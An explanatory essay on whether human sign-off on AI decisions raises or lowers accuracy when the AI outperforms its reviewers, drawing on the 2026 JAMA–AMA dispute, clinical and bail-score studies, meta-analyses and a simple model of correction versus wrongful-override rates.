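# Human Review of AI Decisions When the AI Is More Accurate Than the Reviewers

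## The problem of checking a system that is more accurate than its checkers

Human review of AI decisions means having a person check an AI system's output before or after it takes effect. Hospitals, courts, benefits agencies, airlines and carmakers use some version of it, and in some fields the law requires it. The practice developed around systems that were worse than the experts who checked them. Some AI systems are now right more often than the people available to check them, so a check can add more errors than it removes. People may still want the check for other reasons, such as having someone who answers for the decision or who notices when the system fails in a way nobody tested for.

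In some virtual urgent care visits, a patient with a cough or a urinary complaint opens a chat window, and an AI system asks questions and writes a treatment recommendation. A physician with access to that recommendation then sees the patient and decides what to do. Zeltzer and colleagues studied 461 such visits with real patients for the *Annals of Internal Medicine* and found that the physicians' recommendations were worse than the system's. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler rely heavily on this result in their reply to the physician Robert Wachter, which appears in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026).

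*Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a commentary in Sensible Medicine, lists several limits of the study. The patients' complaints were simple, mostly respiratory and urinary. In 21% of cases, the system's confidence was too low for it to recommend anything. The physicians who scored the recommendations were not blinded, so a preference for one source over the other could have biased their scores. Physicians with access to a recommendation also may not have opened it, in which case they were not checking anything.

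Suppose a clinic compared an AI system with physicians on its own patients, using blinded judges, and found the system more accurate. If the clinic still required a physician's sign-off, some patients would get worse treatment than the system would have given them. If it sent the system's recommendations straight to patients, no person would judge the individual cases, and when a patient was harmed, the clinic could cite the system's error rate but could not name anyone who had made the decision.

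### Reviewers, overrides and loops

The *reviewer*, or checker, is the person who checks an AI system's output. An *override* occurs when the reviewer replaces the system's answer with a different one. Overrides can correct wrong answers, but they can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so review raises accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the new errors.

With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as when a physician signs off on a treatment. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when a driver supervises a car that steers itself. With *deferral*, the system passes selected cases to a person and decides the rest alone. The urgent-care system did something close to this when it gave no recommendation in a fifth of cases.

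All of these arrangements involve a person in individual decisions. A person can instead supervise the system as a whole by deciding which cases it may handle, scoring a sample of its decisions, looking for groups of people it serves badly, and taking it out of service if the results slip. The supervisor can do this without being better than the system at any single case. Real arrangements often combine the two kinds of oversight. UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2025, gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. As a physician explains in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, clinicians set its targets and limits, and within those the system gives patients doses, withholds advice, or tells them to seek help.

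### Why sign-off became the usual safeguard

Expert sign-off is worthwhile when the system is weaker than the expert, because the expert catches many of the system's errors in little time and adds few new ones. Meta-analyses of people working with AI support this for tasks where people working alone outperformed the AI.

Regulators still rely on this logic. In January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance so that software falls outside medical-device regulation if a physician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. The standard example is a warning about drug interactions before a doctor signs a prescription. *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), by an emergency physician who has joined a company that offers AI care, describes the change and notes that the exemption covers AI only with a doctor in the loop. Payment and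 liability rest on the same assumption. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, US reimbursement has no category for care without a clinician. A good deal of law and money therefore now depends on human review, and the safeguard would not end by itself if the original reason for it disappeared.

### The dispute of August 2026

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argued that generative AI already matches or beats licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: eliciting the relevant information from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows the guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose skill. They also argued that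 once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is better than the two together, so a human in or on the loop to correct errors will probably make the results worse. They forecast that AI working alone will be ready for "some, maybe many" cognitive workflows by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the main evidence. In 159 simulated consultations, physician judges rated AMIE, a Google system, favourably for eliciting the patient's complaint 97% of the time, against 50% for physicians. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on a subset of 302. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis on 56 hard cases about four times as often as physicians did, but those physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Physicians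 normally have these resources, so the factor of four surely overstates the gap. A randomised trial of insulin dosing in real patients provides stronger evidence. Those who used a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care. However, adjusting one drug towards a target is a much narrower task than diagnosis.

All four comparisons set AI against physicians. As Medical Economics describes them, none measures what happens when a physician checks the AI's answers, so they support the claim about accuracy but not the claim about having a human in the loop. For that second claim, Emanuel and colleagues rely on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, a review of 52 clinical studies, and the tendency of trained experts to reject algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are.

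In an interview reported in Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel said that if an AI system is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can also introduce errors, and that the better the system gets, the more likely a correction is to be a mistake. Such a system makes one error in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches that error but wrongly overrides two of the 999 right answers has left the patients worse off overall.

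Even so, a human may still improve a machine's decisions for some time after the machine becomes more accurate. This happened in chess, which Medical Economics brings up as a possible model for medicine. An unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, but the best teams of humans and computers stayed ahead of computers alone for some years after that, until some point before 2017. During those years, a player who would have lost to the machine could still improve its play. Someone who is less accurate overall can still be right in particular places where the machine is wrong. Whether physicians are in that position, and for how long, should be measured task by task.

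Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and that a few recent studies still found physicians level with AI or ahead of it, for instance in diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. They also concede that adversarial tests still find unpredictable behaviour in language models. Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol said the case for AI's superiority "remains unproven". On the other hand, most of the studies did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, so the published evidence lags behind the systems that clinics could use now.

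Two of the four authors also have money at stake. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, was an early investor in OpenAI, which made the o3 model in the diagnosis study. He has also invested in Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company run by his son and co-author, Neal Khosla. Curai keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. Vinod Khosla's follow-up essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, disclosed the investment and called for experiments with AI in control. A company that pays doctors to supervise its AI stands to gain if supervision becomes optional. This is a reason to compare the authors' reading of the literature with other people's, and the studies are public, so readers can check them.

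### The reply from the American Medical Association

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, responded within days. "Physicians have to be in the loop," he told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, and he doubted that performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, Whyte argues that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, and that human judgment and intuition matter as well as accurate diagnosis and treatment. He also objected that many of the studies were simulations or lacked blinding, and that not all of them support the thesis. TecnoAndroid reports that Emanuel replied that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast concerns the next four years.

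In the same week, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society, a digital health non-profit, released a framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). The framework was not a response to the *JAMA* essay. The Digital Medicine Society (2026) had held a working session in May to define the "non-delegable responsibilities" of physicians, and in June the AMA's delegates had voted for policies that keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). The framework lists five enduring responsibilities: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, stewarding the use of technology, and advancing the profession. Under clinical judgment, the AMA holds that patients will still rely on physicians for "synthesis, discernment, and accountability"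 that technology alone cannot provide.

This is an oddly indirect reply to Emanuel and colleagues. The framework neither claims nor offers evidence that a physician's check makes an accurate system more accurate. One of the jobs it gives physicians is to help define "where human oversight remains essential", which implies that in some places it may not be. Whyte's statement that physicians have to be in the loop is stricter than the document his organisation published. Most doctors seem to agree with Whyte, though they have their own stake in the question. EMARKETER reports that in a survey by Sermo, a network for physicians, 99% of respondents wanted physicians to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none thought AI should manage routine clinical decisions without oversight.

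### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the disagreement over human review comes from treating three questions as one: whether the AI is more accurate than its reviewers, whether their review lowers accuracy, and what other purposes the review serves.

Whether the AI is more accurate depends on the system, the task, the patients and the information the system is given. Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview model the triage notes from 76 real emergency cases in Boston. It reached the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending doctors, according to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*. But a nurse's notes are already a professional's summary. Wachter points to an Oxford study by Bean (2026) in which AI did much worse when laypeople described the case than when it received a clinical vignette. Emanuel and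 Baker-Butler reply that those laypeople were relaying someone else's symptoms, and that a patient with the worst headache of their life would have told the system so. That is a fair objection to the study, but it does not establish how well patients describe their own symptoms.

A clinic could settle all this and still not know whether its sign-off does harm. To find out, it has to score the same cases twice, once using the system's original answer and once using the reviewer's final answer. Emanuel complains that rules on regulation, liability and payment hold back real-world testing, and he is probably right about trials in which AI treats patients alone. The urgent-care study avoided this problem because physicians still made the decisions, and judges later compared those decisions with the system's recorded recommendations. Any organisation that already requires sign-off can make the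 same comparison from its own records while keeping the sign-off in place.

The AMA's case is strongest on what else the check is for, a question that accuracy figures alone cannot answer. A reviewer may provide accountability, so that an identifiable person answers for the decision and faces consequences for it. The physicians Parsons and Rodman hold that AI cannot take over this role, however accurate it becomes (*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, UVA Research News, 2026). A reviewer may also provide an explanation the patient can follow, or legitimacy, which gives people reason to accept a result they dislike. And a reviewer may catch a kind of failure that the tests never included. These are all claims about what sign-off achieves, and any of them could be false in a clinic where a tired physician approves a long queue of results with a click.

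Wachter grants that doctors "may sometimes get in the way" of a better system, but he bases his case for keeping them on the other services they provide. He compares them to doormen, who were expected to lose their jobs to automatic doors but are still employed in expensive buildings, where they also take in parcels and listen to complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman does not kill anyone. Both points can be true, because the doorman's other services never depended on his controlling the door. A physician could break bad news, help a patient choose between treatments and take responsibility for the clinic's use of the system without having the power to override each diagnosis. Emanuel himself wants hospitals to keep skilled doctors who can work when a power cut or a cyberattack takes the computers down. Hospitals could maintain those skills by having doctors work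 some cases unaided.

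## What it means for an AI system to be more accurate than its checkers

"More accurate" here means that, on the same cases, an AI system's answers match an independent measure of the right answer (the *reference standard*) more often than its reviewers' answers do. A clinic that wants to drop its physicians' sign-off needs to know whether this is true of the system it uses, the patients it sees and the physicians who now check the system. A general claim that AI beats doctors isn't enough. Counting right answers also treats all errors alike, so anyone making the claim also needs to state how bad each kind of error is.

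### What the claim has to specify

The task has to be narrow enough to score. "Diagnosis" can mean naming the most likely disease, putting the right disease somewhere on a list of five, or deciding whether someone can safely go home. A system can be good at one of these and poor at another.

The reference standard has to be more trustworthy than the answers it grades. Studies of bail and parole usually use rearrests or new convictions as the standard. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that many crimes go unreported and that the recorded number depends partly on police resources. They put more trust in missed court dates, which don't depend on how many officers a district has.

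An AI system's accuracy should be compared with that of the people who would actually check its decisions. If a hospital's on-call staff would check the system at night, the hospital would learn little from comparing it with the country's best specialists. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues in which the algorithm was more accurate than some judges and less accurate than others. The judges who did better than the algorithm seem to have made good use of facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

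The population matters because an average can hide a group that the system serves badly. Suppose a system and a team of physicians each assess the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom belong to a group that rarely appears in the system's training data:

| Correct answers | 900 other patients | 100 patients in the smaller group | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 855 (95%) | 70 (70%) | 925 (92.5%) |
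| Physicians | 810 (90%) | 85 (85%) | 895 (89.5%) |

The system makes 30 fewer errors overall, and twice as many in the smaller group.

A system can also be more accurate and do more harm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition. The system misses 20 of them and raises 20 false alarms, so it is right 96% of the time. The physicians miss 5 and raise 75 false alarms, so they are right 92% of the time. The more accurate option sends home 15 more people who are seriously ill. To compare the two, someone has to decide how much harm a false alarm does relative to a miss. Call that ratio ℓ:

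total harm = misses + ℓ × false alarms

The system's total is 20 + 20ℓ and the physicians' is 5 + 75ℓ. The two are equal when ℓ is 15/55, or about 0.27. The system is better if a false alarm does more than about a quarter of the harm of a miss. Otherwise, the physicians are better. With chest pain, a false alarm may mean a night of tests and a miss may mean death, so most people would put ℓ far below 0.27.

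Accuracy figures cannot determine ℓ, because it is a judgment about values. Without ℓ, those figures can be misleading. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that where fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that predicts nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time.

### The selective labels problem

All of this assumes that someone can find out the right answer, and courts often can't. A judge deciding on bail is partly predicting what the defendant will do after release. The court eventually learns whether the prediction was right if the judge releases the defendant, but it never learns whether a detained defendant would have offended. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decisions under study also determine which outcomes anyone can observe. It affects the algorithm's score as much as the judge's. When an algorithm would have released someone whom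 the judge detained, nobody can say which of them was right. Medicine has a similar problem, for instance when only patients with a suspicious scan get a biopsy.

Judges see things that the records leave out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, so the defendants they detain may differ from the ones they release, even when their ages and records match. Detained defendants therefore might not have behaved as the released ones did.

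Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found a better way to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Cases went to judges at random, so the extra defendants released by lenient judges gave evidence about those jailed by stricter ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in the simulations, a machine-learning model could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, which is hard to defend on any view of bail. Still, even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, and for them the researchers had to test different assumptions. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the data while assuming less about judges' aims. Giving the algorithm only the decisions where judges made systematic mistakes led to better results than leaving every decision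 to judges. Whether giving it every decision also improved results depended on the policy preferences assumed.

### A randomised trial of a bail score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, *PNAS*, September 2025) relies on fewer assumptions because it reports an experiment. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release arrestees on a signature or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The analysis covered 1,891 first-arrest cases, and the judge saw the recommendation in a random half of them.

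Random assignment solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose coin flips divide arrestees into two groups of 1,000, and the judge sees the score for only one group. Nobody knows how many people in each group would stay out of trouble if released, but the number should be about the same in both. If the judge releases 620 such people with the score and 600 without it, and requires cash bail from the rest of them, then the judge imposed about 20 fewer needless bails with the score, though the total number of needless bails remains unknown.

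In the real trial, the recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge erred, either by setting bail needlessly or by releasing someone who was then arrested again.

The trial had no group in which decisions followed the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well that would have worked. The longer preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), shows where the uncertainty comes from. In the 943 cases that the judge decided without the score, the judge released 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail, and the records show how those people behaved. The judge also required cash bail from 89 people for whom the score recommended release on a signature alone. Nobody knows how those 89 would have behaved if released that way, so the range allows for every possibility.

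Even with that allowance, following the score alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. The score's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's for non-white arrestees. For arrestees as a whole, the ranking depends on ℓ, the harm of a needless bail relative to the harm of a release that leads to a new crime. The judge was clearly better if ℓ was at least 1.78. Below that, the data did not show which was better, and the score was not clearly better at any value from 0.01 to 100. For new *violent* crime, the judge was better if ℓ was at least 0.35. The researchers also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and told it to act as a Dane County judge. Its decisions were also harsher than the real judge's and would have led to more needless bail.

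So replacing this judge with either algorithm would have made the classification of arrestees worse, mainly through needless bail. But the results are interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and a single judge held all the hearings, between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Greiner told the Gazette that the algorithm seemed to have been set too harshly, and he and his co-author Kosuke Imai argued that recalibration could fix this. If they are right, the problem was at least partly that the formula recommended bail at too low a level of risk, and the same scores with a higher threshold might have done better.

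The systems are also old and simple. The PSA was in use by 2017, and its points seem to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with the weights rounded to whole numbers. Llama 3 came out before the first reasoning models and had only the score's inputs, while the judge had a hearing. The trial is good evidence that a court shouldn't assume its algorithm is better than its judge, but it can't show how a current system with the full case file would do.

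### Seventy-six emergency patients

Medicine has an easier time with reference standards, because doctors often find out later what was wrong. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April, made use of this. The triage scores from their Boston emergency cases were among the evidence in the August dispute, but the study followed the same 76 patients through two later stages as well. At each stage OpenAI's o1 model and two attending internists read the same notes and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other internists, who did not know which lists came from the model, graded them. The figures show how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

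| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the better physician was largest at triage, when the notes contained the least information. By admission the lead had shrunk to two patients out of 76, and the researchers found no significant difference at that stage. The blinding worked well, since the two graders nearly always answered "can't tell" when asked to guess the source. However, they gave the same score only 54% of the time.

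The other experiments used written cases and an early version of the model, o1-preview. On 143 published diagnostic puzzles, its list of possible diagnoses included the right answer 78% of the time. On five cases about managing a patient's care, its median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians in an earlier study using their usual reference sources. On six older diagnostic cases, it scored 97%, against 74% for physicians, but with so few cases the gap could have been due to chance.

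The model o1-preview was not significantly better than attending physicians or residents on "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones a doctor must consider at once. This measure is the closest to ℓ, but it comes from only 18 cases, too few to show whether o1-preview has an advantage.

The preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, reports that the hospital had admitted all of the emergency patients. Its results therefore don't cover people whom the emergency department sent home, for whom a missed heart attack would be most dangerous. The nurse's triage notes already included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later notes included the treating doctors' examinations and reasoning. Both the model and the two internists, who never met the patients, built on that work.

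Brodeur and colleagues note that the text left out audible signs of distress and medical images. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models are good at combining information that a physician has selected, but not at examining a patient or getting information from other people. Whyte of the AMA asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. The study cannot answer that question. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors mostly decide who needs attention first, what to do immediately and where the patient should go next, and that the study scored none of those decisions.

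The study is still strong evidence for the narrower claim that o1 got more out of the early notes than two qualified internists did. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December, so both were well over a year old when *Science* published the results. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well. But making up for the missing patients and the missing bedside information would take a different study, not just a better model.

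### Better decisions and the same outcomes

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji objects to Emanuel and colleagues that a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better care. Hospitals have spent decades measuring processes, such as whether a doctor ordered the recommended test. Some of these measures track patients' health closely, but others came into wide use on weak evidence, and hospitals that improved on them did not necessarily give better care. Ranji argues that many studies cited as evidence that AI can outperform physicians also measure processes.

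His example is AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes and warns them of possible mistakes, at a chain of Kenyan clinics. In an early study of nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* (2025). *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial, then tested the tool with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Decisions and documentation improved again. But ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

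The trial supports Ranji's warning, but it doesn't show that better decisions were useless. Failures were so rare that, if the two arms were about equal in size, a 16% cut would have spared only about 15 patients, and a trial this size could easily miss that. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and it advised clinicians rather than replacing them, so the result is little evidence of how a newer system would perform deciding alone. The trial does show that a 16% cut in errors can't be assumed to mean 16% fewer sick patients.

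### When an organisation has established the premise

Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* why sound evidence from one setting often doesn't apply in another. A test result supports a claim about a deployment only if the two match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if someone has separately shown that any mismatch doesn't matter. Reynolds cites sellers of legal-research software who advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (made-up content) because of how the tools were built. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

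An organisation can say that its AI is more accurate than its reviewers when it can answer yes to these questions:

1. Did it test the version it uses, with the inputs that version gets in daily work?
2. Did the test cases come from its own recent caseload, with enough people from each group that the system might serve badly?
3. Did the reviewers who would do the checking answer the same cases before seeing the system's answers, with their normal time and information?
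4. Did graders who could not tell the sources apart score both sets of answers against a reference standard that neither side had set? Where decisions hide outcomes, did the organisation use randomisation or report a range?
5. Did it fix the relative cost of each error before seeing the results, and does the system still win at that cost by more than chance would explain?
6. If it scored a process, does other evidence tie that process to the outcome it cares about?

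Few published studies would pass all six for any particular hospital or court, and most were not designed to. A single organisation can pass more easily than it might seem, because it only has to test its own cases. It will often pass for some tasks but not others. A clinic that passes for urinary complaints has shown that the AI is more accurate than its reviewers only for those complaints, and it has to test again when the vendor replaces the model.

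## How a human check changes accuracy

A reviewer can change an AI system's accuracy only by overriding it, because approving an answer leaves it unchanged. The effect therefore depends on two rates. The *correction rate*, c, is the share of the system's wrong answers that the reviewer turns into right ones. The *wrongful override rate*, w, is the share of its right answers that the reviewer turns into wrong ones.

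### The condition under which review helps

Suppose the system is right with probability a. A case can end with the right answer in two ways. The system may be right and the reviewer may leave its answer alone, which happens with probability a(1 − w). Or the system may be wrong and the reviewer may correct it, which happens with probability (1 − a)c. So:

accuracy after review = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

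Subtracting a, the system's own accuracy, leaves (1 − a)c − aw, which is the corrections minus the new errors. This is positive only if

c / w > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the system gives for each wrong one. It rises steeply as the system improves. The last column below shows what happens when the same reviewer, with c = 0.40 and w = 0.04, checks systems of different accuracy:

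| System's accuracy | c/w needed for review to help | Accuracy after this reviewer's check |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 84.8% |
| 90% | 9 | 90.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 93.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 95.4% |

In the 95% row, the system gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and 50 wrong. The reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 errors but changes 38 of the 950 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 932 cases right. The reviewer is fairly careful and leaves 96% of the right answers alone, but accuracy still falls because right answers outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1.

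The reviewer's ratio of c to w is 10, so review raises accuracy when the system is right less than about 91% of the time. Above that, the same reviewer working in the same way lowers it. A hospital that buys a more accurate system and keeps the same check gets only a little over half of the improvement, because at these rates each extra point of system accuracy adds 0.56 points to the accuracy of the final decisions.

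The table assumes that c and w stay fixed as the system improves. But they may change, because the remaining errors may be easier or harder to spot and reviewers may become less vigilant and lose skill.

The condition doesn't include the reviewer's own accuracy. If reviewers always substituted their own answer, the final accuracy would equal theirs, so they would have to be more accurate than the system to improve it. Less accurate reviewers can still help if they choose their overrides well, as human chess players did for some years. In the example, only 20 of the 58 overrides are corrections.

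### Weighing the errors by their harm

A check that lowers accuracy can still reduce harm if the errors it removes are worse than the ones it adds. Let k be the harm that a typical wrongful override does, divided by the harm that a typical correction prevents. Review reduces total harm if

c / w > k × a / (1 − a)

In the example, 38 wrongful overrides stand against 20 corrections, so review reduces harm if k is below 20/38, or about 0.53.

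Suppose the 20 corrections are all cases of disease that the system missed, and the 38 wrongful overrides are all false alarms. Then k equals ℓ, the harm of a false alarm relative to a miss. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) estimated this ratio in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* from the treatment decisions of radiologists reading chest X-rays. The median radiologist acted as if a false alarm was half as bad as a miss. At that ratio, the 38 false alarms do as much harm as 19 misses, and the reviewer prevents 20 misses, so review slightly reduces total harm even though it lowers accuracy by 1.8 points.

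If the reviewer instead makes the opposite kinds of change, clearing 20 false alarms and dismissing 38 real findings, accuracy is still 93.2%. But at the same rate, the check does nearly four times as much harm as it prevents. An organisation that only knows how often its reviewers override the system can't tell these two situations apart.

### How often reviewers fix and spoil answers

Few studies report c and w directly, but some report similar figures. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors among the system's ratings and asked experts whether they agreed with each rating. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If every objection had led to the right replacement, c/w would have been 4.4, enough to improve a system with accuracy up to about 81%. That ratio is generous, because the experts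 often objected to a rating without changing their own.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) looked at cases where a person and an AI adviser disagreed. People mostly stuck to their own answer. They rejected 80% of the wrong advice, but also 66% of the right advice.

The same study also had a second person settle the disagreement independently. These tiebreakers caught fewer of the AI's errors than people who simply took advice, rejecting only 47% of its wrong answers, but they also rejected fewer of its right answers, only 29%. Since the AI was right far more often than it was wrong, the final decisions were more accurate. Training that urges reviewers to catch more errors could easily backfire if it also leads them to reject more right answers.

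### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis on which Emanuel and colleagues rely, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI, so the researchers could test for both *augmentation*, which means that people with AI do better than people alone, and *synergy*, which means that they do better than both people alone and AI alone.

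The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of −0.5 for synergy means that people working with AI scored half a standard deviation below the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
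|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

Many organisations believe that their human-AI teams work well because they compare the team with what their staff did before, and the team does better (first row). When the AI is more accurate than its reviewers, the relevant comparison is in the third row, where the team does worse than the AI alone.

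The gap between the last two rows is probably due partly to humans making the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations. People who are better than the AI can ignore it and still match the benchmark, which is their own performance. For people who are worse than the AI, the benchmark is the AI's performance, and they lose ground whenever they replace one of its right answers with a wrong one.

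Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from one research group. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

When the AI is 73% accurate, human review improves accuracy only if the share of the AI's errors that people correct is more than about 2.7 times the share of its right answers that they spoil. People were well above this ratio on the bird task. To reach 90% accuracy, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors and spoiled no more than 14% of its right answers. On the hotel reviews, they spoiled more answers than they fixed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better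 at knowing when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but two tasks aren't enough to establish it. Another possible explanation is that people and the AI made different mistakes on the birds but similar ones on the reviews.

People are also bad at detecting lies. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 online participants true and false written statements about events such as car accidents, each with a verdict attributed to an AI. The researchers had made up the verdicts so that 89% were right in one condition, and they told participants how accurate the AI was.

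The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.50. The AI alone scored 0.90, and participants, who saw its verdicts before giving their own, scored 0.76. In the other condition, where the AI was right only 54% of the time, participants scored 0.57 and the AI scored 0.54, a difference that could have been due to chance.

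Participants mostly went wrong by disbelieving the AI's accusations of lying. On a 100-point scale, they moved the accurate AI's "lie" verdicts about 17 points towards truth, but its "truth" verdicts only about 3 points towards lying. Loconte and colleagues also found that people moved further from the AI when it was more confident. This is weaker evidence of bad judgment than it seems, because someone who leaves the slider near the middle is always further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. The researchers also assigned the confidence levels at random, so a confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a less confident one.

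In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* lists baggage screening, face matching and sports betting as other tasks where people with AI have done worse than the AI alone. It suggests that people underestimate the AI, and that those legally responsible for a decision feel they need to contribute to it. If that's right, rules that make a reviewer personally responsible could raise w.

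Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used older, non-generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The update includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The augmentation effect was +0.53, close to the earlier figure.

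Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so we cannot tell from the other 91% whether the person made the AI's answers better or worse. Among the 171, synergy was −0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding outlying experiments weakened it to −0.20.

The −0.35 is an average over all 171, whether the AI or the person was better alone, so the right comparison is with the earlier −0.23, not the −0.54. It doesn't show that the penalty for checking a better AI has shrunk. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably underrepresents the newest models.

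### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better reader

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues went further than most by measuring how experts combined an AI's predictions with their own judgment. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospital. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital provided the reference standard.

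The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never had, cut their average error by 4%, so they did have useful information that the AI lacked.

The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. The AI's predictions improved reviewers' accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. The reduction needs explaining, because someone who uses information correctly should not do worse, on average, when given more of it.

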